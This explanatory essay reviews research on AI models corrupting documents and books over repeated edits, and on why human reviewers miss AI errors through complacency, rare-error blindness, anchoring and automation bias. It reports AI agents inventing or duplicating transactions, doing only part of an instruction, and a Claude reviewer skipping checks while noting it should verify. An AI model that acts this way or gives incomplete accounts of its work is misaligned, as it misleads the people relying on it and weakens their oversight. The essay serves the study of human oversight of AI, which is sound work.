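Losses slowed late in the longer test partly because it reused the same edits. Each document had only five to ten pairs of edits, and a model does less new damage when it repeats an edit than when it makes a new one. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the content when it repeated one pair of edits ten times, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied. The slowdown may also come from the mix of fragile and sturdy documents, just as a mix of hard and easy tasks can make an agent's risk of failure seem to fall. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that a document becomes safer to edit, particularly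 if its users keep requesting new edits.

The average is also misleading because most of the damage came from a few large failures. Laban and colleagues counted a failure as critical if the score fell by at least 10 points during one pair of edits. These failures caused 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and an even larger share for most other models. The document came back almost perfect in many rounds before a single round destroyed a large part of it.

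| Model | Runs with a critical failure after 2 interactions | Runs with one after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 77.2% | 96.4% |

GPT 5.4 lost an average of 26.4 points per run to critical failures. Only 55.2% of its runs had one, so the average loss from critical failures in those runs was about 48 points (26.4 / 0.552). The same calculation gives about 50 points for Gemini. The better model had critical failures in fewer runs, but those runs lost about as many points to them.

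The average loss of 28.5% therefore combines many documents that stayed largely intact with others that lost around half their content. A user who checks GPT 5.4's first pair of edits has an 86% chance of finding no critical failure. If the user then stops checking, there is still a substantial chance of a critical failure by the end of the editing.

### Missing content and wrong content

Laban and colleagues also separated deletion, where content disappears, from corruption, where content remains but is wrong. If a ledger of 100 entries came back with 96 and scored 80%, they would attribute 4 points of the 20-point loss to the missing entries and the other 16 to corruption.

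By this measure, deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for two weak models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A ledger that has lost 30 of its 100 entries is visibly shorter, but one that still has all 100 entries and 20 wrong amounts looks normal until someone compares it with the original. The stronger models did less damage, but a larger share of it was subtle errors.

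This measure can miss deletions, because a model that drops four entries and invents four others appears to have deleted nothing. The researchers also labelled individual failures by type. This showed a difference in the same direction, but a smaller one, with deletion making up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT 4o.

General-purpose software for comparing documents also detected the damage poorly. The researchers asked GPT 5.4 to judge how closely the returned documents matched the originals. When the two versions were of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the detailed scores. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals.

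### How far the results apply to real work

Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. The benchmark did not measure whether users were satisfied or got their work done, and the test system was much simpler than a commercial product. Microsoft says deployed products can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools, but it sells such products and gives no figures for how much these measures help.

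The test is also limited to reversible edits, and it scores each edit together with its reversal, so a poor edit can score well if it is easy to undo. The researchers had an AI judge examine 12,409 steps, and it found that models had carried out only part of the instruction in about one in six. Partial edits are often easier to reverse, so the scores may be too high. The documents were also much shorter than many contracts and ledgers, which makes the test easier than real work.

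The main outside criticism concerns the tools. In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a discussion among programmers on Hacker News, Simon Willison argued that the test encouraged models to read a whole file and write it out again. Modern coding agents have commands that replace one passage without rewriting the rest. Willison expected that an experienced engineer could get better scores from the same models by improving the tools.

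This objection is strong for small changes, because an agent that replaces one clause of a contract can't damage the other clauses if it never rewrites them. The objection is weaker for the ledger, because splitting it by category moves every entry. A short program could move the entries without retyping them, but it would still put any entry the model had misclassified in the wrong file. The models in the test could already run Python code. GPT 5.4 did so for about half of its edits, yet it did worse with tools than without them.

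Programmers also disagree about how much better tools would help. One participant in the Hacker News discussion, who builds coding agents, doubted that replacing passages is more accurate than rewriting the whole file. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, suggested in July 2026 that models can become so adapted to one product's editing tool that they work poorly with a similar tool elsewhere. If so, DELEGATE-52 may underestimate what a model can do inside its developer's own product, and a firm that builds its own editing system would have the same problem as the researchers.

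DELEGATE-52 also has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether the models did more damage than people would. Several critics pointed out that a person who had to retype a whole document 20 times would damage it too. But an accountant who needs a ledger in date order would use a spreadsheet's sort function, which doesn't retype anything. A fair comparison, which no one has run yet, would let both people and AI systems use their normal tools.

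### Newer models and later tests

OpenAI's models improved quickly on the benchmark. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o kept 14.7% of the content after 20 interactions, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%, so the loss fell by two-thirds. The study includes no model released after March 2026, so the best current models would probably do less damage in the same test than these scores suggest.

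Later benchmarks do not repeat the 20-interaction test but examine related problems in newer systems. *DocOps* (July 2026), a document-editing benchmark, found that agents could complete local edits while losing track of the document as a whole. Models had similar difficulty with splitting and merging in DELEGATE-52.

*The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) introduced a test of whether agents preserve the rest of an Office file when they edit part of it. Some of the automatic checks were too strict, so the results need careful reading. One check rejected an agent's exact figure because the reference answer was rounded. *WordEval* (November 2026), a benchmark for Word documents, detects editing failures that comparing the visible text or a screenshot would miss, but it warns that a high score does not show that an agent is safe over a long series of edits.

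Financial spreadsheets provide the clearest sign of how errors change as agents improve. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) compared 12 Claude and GPT agents with eight agents based on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models. The Claude and GPT agents made calculation errors on fewer tasks, and for different reasons:

| Cause of failed attempts | Claude and GPT agents | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the task or poor professional judgment | 85% | 52% |
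| Errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet | 13% | 47% |

The stronger agents made far fewer building errors but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment. One agent had to account for salaries paid every two weeks but entered the full monthly salary each time. Such a spreadsheet can open normally and add up correctly while greatly overstating staff costs. As in DELEGATE-52, the errors that remained in better systems were harder to notice.

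### Keeping books from month to month

Errors in accounts can carry over from month to month because each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances. If an agent records a $5,000 supplier invoice twice in January, the company's recorded debts will be $5,000 too high until someone removes the duplicate. Double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction as equal debits and credits, won't reveal the duplicate because both entries balance.

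Other mistakes cancel out over the year but make the monthly figures wrong. If a company pays $12,000 in January for a year's insurance, it should normally record $1,000 of expense each month. If an agent records the whole amount in January, that month's profit will be $11,000 too low and the profit for each of the next 11 months will be $1,000 too high.

Penrose, a company that develops AI for accounting, tested this kind of work in 2025 with AccountingBench. Its researchers gave models a year of financial records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, asked them to close the books each month, and compared the results with a certified public accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Their performance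 got worse as the months went on.

A trial that ended after one month would have missed this decline. Even the early result could hide errors, since 1% of a $500,000 balance is $5,000, and a balance can look right because two wrong entries cancel out. AccountingBench covers one company and models from 2025, and Penrose has a commercial interest in the subject. The benchmark is evidence that good first-month results may not last, but it can't show how quickly current agents' books would become inaccurate.

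*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how such drift can start. The paper examines the notes that agents kept while tracking shared expenses during a conversation. The most common error was leaving out a transaction, but agents also recorded some transactions twice and invented others. One set of notes, made with Gemini 2.5 Pro, contained a payment for a "sandwich" that nobody had mentioned, which would make any later calculation of who owed what wrong.

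ERP News reports that in an April 2026 test by DualEntry, models were more than 90% accurate at classifying transactions and making journal entries, but their accuracy fell sharply on more complex work such as the month-end close. DualEntry sells accounting software, so its results call for the same caution as Penrose's. Still, the gap is unsurprising, because the month-end close depends on all of the month's entries.

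A larger test of newer models also found low reliability. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks that accounting experts had written and solved, such as reconciling accounts and recording expenses. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. Given eight attempts at each task, no model succeeded at least once on more than 21.5% of tasks (about 34), and no model succeeded all eight times on more than 2.6% (about four).

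A company needs its books to be right every month, so the 2.6% figure is more relevant to unattended bookkeeping than the 21.5%. But Benchek and colleagues measured repeated attempts at the same task, whereas March's accounts carry over any errors left in February's.

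## Why reviewers miss rare errors

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when the AI makes fewer of them. Suppose a firm replaces an AI system that gets 2% of documents wrong with one that gets 1% wrong. Its reviewers caught 60% of the old system's errors, but they read less carefully now that errors are rarer, and catch only 20%. In every 1,000 documents, they used to find 12 of 20 errors and now find 2 of 10, so 8 wrong documents still get through.

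This effect is limited because reviewers can't miss more errors than the AI makes. A system with an error rate below 0.8% would let fewer wrong documents through than the original system, even if nobody read them. The risk is greatest when the AI gets somewhat better and reviewers become much less careful.

### Looking less closely after repeated success

Psychologists call it "automation complacency" when people monitor an automated system less than they should and miss its failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that both experts and novices show it, and that it is more likely with highly reliable systems. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says clinicians are least likely to catch errors when they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine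 to Me* (2026), and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Some of this is sensible, since checking takes time and a reliable system needs less of it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, modelled a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of a missed error. A draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the chance that the reviewer still hasn't found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. An error costs R minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and c minutes to deal with later if not. The expected total cost in minutes is:

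V + q × R × (1 − e^(−V/κ)) + q × c × e^(−V/κ)

The reviewer should stop when one more minute of checking would save less than a minute later. Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives:

q × e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R)

The left side is the missed-error rate, and the right side does not depend on q. A reviewer who knows the AI's error rate and minimises total time will therefore miss errors at the same rate however good the AI is, until the AI's error rate falls below κ / (c − R). Below that threshold, checking is not worth the time. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to fix, and 600 to deal with if missed, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to four error rates.

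| AI's error rate per draft | Checking time per draft | Catch rate | Missed-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The 2% and 1% rows roughly match the firm's situation in the opening example. Better AI saves this firm time, but its documents don't get more accurate until the error rate drops below the threshold.

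The model assumes the reviewer knows the true error rate. In practice, reviewers may estimate it from the errors they find, which leaves out the ones they miss. A reviewer who catches 58% of errors when 2% of drafts are wrong finds errors in about 1.2% of drafts. If they take that as the true rate, the formula cuts their checking to about 1.5 minutes and their catch rate to 26%. They then find errors in only 0.5% of drafts, which is below the threshold, so they stop checking and every error gets through. Real reviewers don't follow a formula, and other people tell them about some of the errors they miss.

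Lijo tested how a false belief about the error rate affects AI reviewers. A Claude model checked briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up the originals in company filings. In one experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. When Lijo told the model the true rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of all briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling the model to treat the 3% rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. The model was following costs Lijo had written into its instructions, so this is not evidence about people.

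Employers can't easily use bonuses to keep reviewers checking carefully. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose careful checking catches every error but costs a reviewer $1 of effort per document. If the AI gets 10% of documents wrong, checking raises the chance that a document is correct by 10 percentage points, so a bonus of $10 per correct document covers the effort. If the AI gets 1% wrong, the bonus has to be $100.

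People rely less on AI after seeing it fail, but the change can be small. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid if the tool kept succeeding at the same rate |
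|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column shows the most that a person indifferent to risk would pay. Actual bids fell by only $0.06 between the first and last rows, while the amounts in that column fell by $0.20. One likely reason is that participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool.

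Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. Average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment measured how willing people were to use a tool, not how carefully they checked its work. Participants also learned about every failure, whereas people see only some subtle errors, so subtle errors should reduce reliance even less.

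Complacency isn't universal. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people generally rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. They would reject some good advice and waste time on checks. Checking a better system less is therefore a mistake only when attention falls faster than the risk.

### Missing targets because they are rare

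Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they examine every item. Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have also found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

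*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether rare targets are harder to see or people want more evidence before reporting one. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. A reviewer with the same bias might query a slightly odd figure in a batch full of mistakes but let it pass in a batch that has been clean so far.

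The shift did not differ significantly between professionals and novices, so experience may offer little protection. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8 standard deviations, because less precise studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a simpler explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people look for a coloured T among Ls 1,420 times each, with a target present in either 10% or 50% of searches. After a quarter of the searches, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. This evidence is correlational, because they could vary how often targets appeared but not whose mind wandered. Boredom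 and reluctance could also contribute.

A second reviewer may not help if both have the same bias. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Epping and colleagues then took the majority verdict of seven randomly chosen judgements for each image. Compared with the average student, majority verdicts reduced misses when cancerous cells were more common but increased them when 10% were cancerous.

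A majority vote strengthens whatever the typical voter already tends to do. If three people each have a 48.9% chance of recognising a cancerous cell, the chance that at least two of them do is 0.489³ + 3 × 0.489² × 0.511, or about 48.3%. This assumes their judgements are independent. In practice, reviewers often make mistakes on the same items, which reduces the value of extra reviewers under any voting rule.

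All of this research used visual tasks, and reading a contract is different from scanning an image. Feedback also matters, since Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. People reviewing AI drafts rarely get such quick feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect of rarity on their work.

### Anchoring on a finished answer

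Reviewers usually see the AI's answer before forming their own. This can lead to anchoring, where the first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. It can also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was accurate or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some people answered without help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model in random order, each with a short justification but no sign of which the model preferred. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three people.

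People's overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with the candidate answers. But on questions that the model got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A gain of 7.3 points on questions that the model got right offset most of this drop in the overall figure.

The model's accuracy was 65.3%, so it would get about 347 of 1,000 questions wrong. People working without AI help would answer about 127 of those correctly, and people with AI help only about 71. A firm that uses human review to catch AI errors would lose about 56 of those 127 corrections, and the loss would be hard to see in its overall accuracy.

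Shi and colleagues tried a second kind of help, in which another model split each question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on questions this model got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on one set of questions the model filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

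The candidate answers were supposed to help people notice when the model's first choice was wrong. When that choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time on two sets of questions, worse than picking at random. They couldn't see which answer the model preferred, so the wrong one must have looked more convincing, which suggests persuasion as much as anchoring.

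The participants were crowd workers from Prolific, not professionals reviewing work in their own field. The comparison is also observational, so differences between the groups or their questions might explain part of the result. The models sometimes had web search when they answered alone but not when they helped people, so people did not always see the answers that the researchers had scored.

Experts who record their own answer before seeing an AI's may be less likely to miss its errors. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own, from 1 to 5 on each of ten criteria. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which gave them 26 usable planted errors. The experts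 had been told that the AI could be wrong, but not that errors had been planted.

The experts also rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores, so they often sensed that something was wrong. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, they caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores. Even when the planted score was four points off, the largest possible gap, they caught only 55%.

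Yet the experts rarely changed their own scores, whether the AI's score was a planted error (21% of ratings) or correct (17%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise bad output without changing their ratings. That was often the right response in this experiment, because the experts had already recorded their own scores, and leaving them unchanged kept the AI's mistake out. But when someone reviewing an AI draft doubts a sentence and does nothing, any error in it stays in the draft.

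### Treating a passed check as proof

Automatic checks can also falsely reassure reviewers. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people, most of them intermediate programmers, each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, silently wrong in two and visibly wrong in two. Participants had to run automatic checks before submitting the code. The correct and the silently wrong code both passed, while the visibly wrong code failed with a comment that explained the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

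Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so a manager could not have used their confidence to decide which code needed another look.

Most participants did try to check the code. The table follows the 71 tasks from the first extra check to the repair.

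| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in different ways. The biggest loss came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A general check might never expose that error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. One participant ran the tests and the required checks and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

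In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. Wang and colleagues found that AI agents also often had evidence of their own mistakes but did not act on it.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

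This result calls for caution because the 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round fixed 38.9% of silent defects, so 50% is a modest improvement. Most of the gap between 50% and 9% comes from the low 9% figure, which two more repairs would have raised to 27%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It is consistent with complacency returning after a single success, but it can't show how long extra care usually lasts.

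The 39% average also depends on the defects the researchers chose, since the share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and some participants said they had put in less effort for that reason. Others came to suspect a trap after seeing their results from the first three tasks. The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, although participants did extra checks about as often in both rounds. In the second round, they aimed their checks better and were better at recognising what the results meant. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but learning what they had missed probably also helped them.

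Better displays may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the standard log of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had serious effects. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

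### Whether catch rates fall far enough to cancel the gain

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught a smaller share of an automated system's failures when the system was more reliable. Even when it failed more often, they caught a smaller share than people doing the task by hand.

How far the catch rate falls matters. For the missed-error rate to stay the same when errors become half as common, the share that reviewers miss has to double, as it does from 40% to 80% in the opening example. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, targets became 50 times rarer, but the share that people missed rose only about fourfold, from 7% to 30%. Although the catch rate got much worse, people missed far fewer targets in total when targets were rare, 3 per 1,000 images compared with 35 when they were common.

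The effect could be stronger in AI-assisted work for two reasons. Wolfe and colleagues changed only how often targets appeared, but the DELEGATE-52 and MBABench results suggest that as AI improves, its errors tend to become harder to notice as well as rarer. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of errors even if they stayed equally alert. Reviewers can also stop reading, whereas participants in a search experiment have to respond to every image.

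Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, used a mathematical model to find when better AI could make joint human-AI results worse. In their model, people divide limited effort between doing each project well and completing more projects. Better AI always improves the total result if people judge its ability correctly, and improves it more slowly if they underrate it. If they overrate it, they can withdraw so much effort that the total gets worse as the AI improves over some range.

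None of these experiments varied a language model's error rate and measured how many errors professionals caught in their own field. The evidence supports the claim that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. An upgrade could leave the rate of missed errors unchanged, as in the opening example. Firms should test for this, but it isn't the expected result of every upgrade.

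## What changes when the user lacks the expertise to check

Some users read every word of an AI's output and still miss its errors, because they don't know the subject well enough to recognise them. Suppose a shop owner has an AI system keep the books, and it records a whole year's insurance as a January expense. The owner compares the entry with the invoice and finds the right supplier, date and amount. An accountant would know to spread the cost over the year.

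The accountant knows what a correct entry looks like, that annual payments are a likely place for this kind of error, and how to test for it, such as by comparing January's insurance expense with February's. A user who lacks any one part of this knowledge can miss an error. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, knew what the code should do but often chose the wrong test. Omissions are especially hard for non-experts to catch, since only someone who knows what a document should contain can notice that something is missing.

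How much a user's lack of expertise matters depends on the task. Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, but anyone who knows the rules can check a finished grid in a minute or two. To check a diagnosis properly, however, a doctor has to weigh the symptoms and the alternatives again, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that the effort of checking may explain why AI has helped doctors with some tasks more than others. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. This kind of AI marks a suspicious area, which a radiologist can check by looking at it. In a trial with 50 physicians working on written cases, the median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians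 had to judge a whole diagnosis, and they could not easily tell when to accept it. Sánchez calls this explanation a hypothesis because the researchers did not measure why the physicians gained so little. The physicians may simply have written poor prompts.

A mark on an image is quick to check, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to check. Sánchez describes another study, in which ten British screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

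### Why experience does not reveal the error rate

A user who can't check individual outputs may also struggle to learn from experience whether a system is reliable. If 1% of outputs contain an error, the chance that 50 outputs in a row contain none is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so most users would see no errors even if they could recognise every one immediately. A user who notices only 40% of errors would see one in 0.4% of outputs, and the chance of seeing none in 50 outputs rises to 0.996^50, or about 82%.

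Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how much a clean record proves. If a share p of outputs is wrong and errors occur independently, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had performed a procedure more than 30 times without a serious complication. For a user with 50 correct outputs and no errors, the upper limit is 6%.

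This assumes that the user would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harmful effects before accepting a report that there were none. If a user notices only a share d of errors, the rule limits the rate of noticeable errors to 3/n, so the limit on the full error rate is 3/(n × d). The table shows how quickly this limit rises as d falls.

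| Share of errors the user can notice | Chance of noticing none in 50 outputs if 1% are wrong | Highest likely error rate after noticing none in 50 | Outputs without a noticed error needed to rule out a rate above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.5% | 6% | 300 |
| 40% | 81.8% | 15% | 750 |
| 10% | 95.1% | 60% | 3,000 |

A clean record is also a poor way for a non-expert to choose between systems. A run of 50 outputs with no noticed errors is about eight times as likely from a system with a 1% error rate as from one with a 5% error rate if the user notices every error, but only 1.2 times as likely if the user notices a tenth of them.

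The user doesn't know which row of the table applies, either. To find out, an expert has to check a sample of the same outputs and count the errors the user missed. Without that check, the user may also misjudge what kinds of errors the system makes. Someone who has only caught misspelt names may start checking names carefully and leave everything else unchecked.

### Wrong advice at different levels of expertise

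*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) tested how radiologists with different amounts of experience respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

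| Experience | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced radiologists were less than 3 points apart in accuracy when the AI's suggestions were correct, but almost 26 points apart when they were wrong. A hospital that judged its staff during a period when the AI made no mistakes might conclude that a beginner with AI was as good as a veteran. Experience was only a partial defence, since even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions.

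Dratsch and colleagues compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so their figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without any. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans without an aneurysm, the AI had wrongly marked one. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that the same false alarm can badly mislead inexperienced readers while having little effect on very experienced ones.

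Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also measured whether people sensed that the advice was wrong. Twenty radiology residents read written reports of fictional breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The researchers made half of the estimates badly wrong. Early-stage residents chose the right next step for the patient in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had finished a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%.

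The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents' median rating was 5 for sound estimates and 1 for wrong ones, so they could usually tell the two apart. The early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3. They were somewhat suspicious of the wrong estimates, but often not enough to overrule them.

These advanced residents held up much better against wrong AI suggestions than the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. One likely reason is that the residents read reports that described the findings in words, and the wrong estimates clearly contradicted those descriptions. The radiologists had to judge the images themselves, so they had less firm evidence against a wrong suggestion. The benefit of experience isn't entirely consistent. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, found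 no significant difference in errors between people with more and less experience.

### Training in AI without more knowledge of the subject

A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group had access to the original recommendations. The other had access to a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

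| Measure | Original recommendations | Errors planted in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. The second group's averages include three cases with unaltered advice. If the second group did as well on those cases as the first group did, it scored about 62% on the altered cases by either measure. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

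As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it shows that training did not prevent the problem but not how much it helped. A course on AI can teach a doctor that some recommendations will be wrong, but recognizing a wrong diagnosis in a particular case depends on medical knowledge. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a prompt to be careful could help.

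The error rates in all of these experiments are far higher than in normal use. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and the other two experiments made half of the advice wrong for at least some participants. If only 1% of suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy would be 0.6 percentage points lower than with perfect suggestions. But 1,000 mammograms would still include 10 with wrong suggestions, and at the accuracy rates in the Dratsch experiment, the inexperienced radiologists would rate about 2 of those 10 correctly and the very experienced 4 or 5.

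Those figures may not carry over to real work. Catch rates tend to fall as errors become rarer, so real users might do worse. But nobody's health depended on the answers in these experiments, and doctors may be more careful with real patients. Wrong advice from people can do similar damage. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

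### People using AI for work outside their field

Doctors and radiologists at least have professional training to fall back on. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read a medical scenario, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

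The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenarios. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. They did worse than the control group at this, and no better at choosing what to do.

Part of the problem was that users left important information out of their first message, as happened in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely. A doctor would know to mention the symptoms that distinguish one disease from another, but a patient may not realise that they matter. As a result, the models named a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations.

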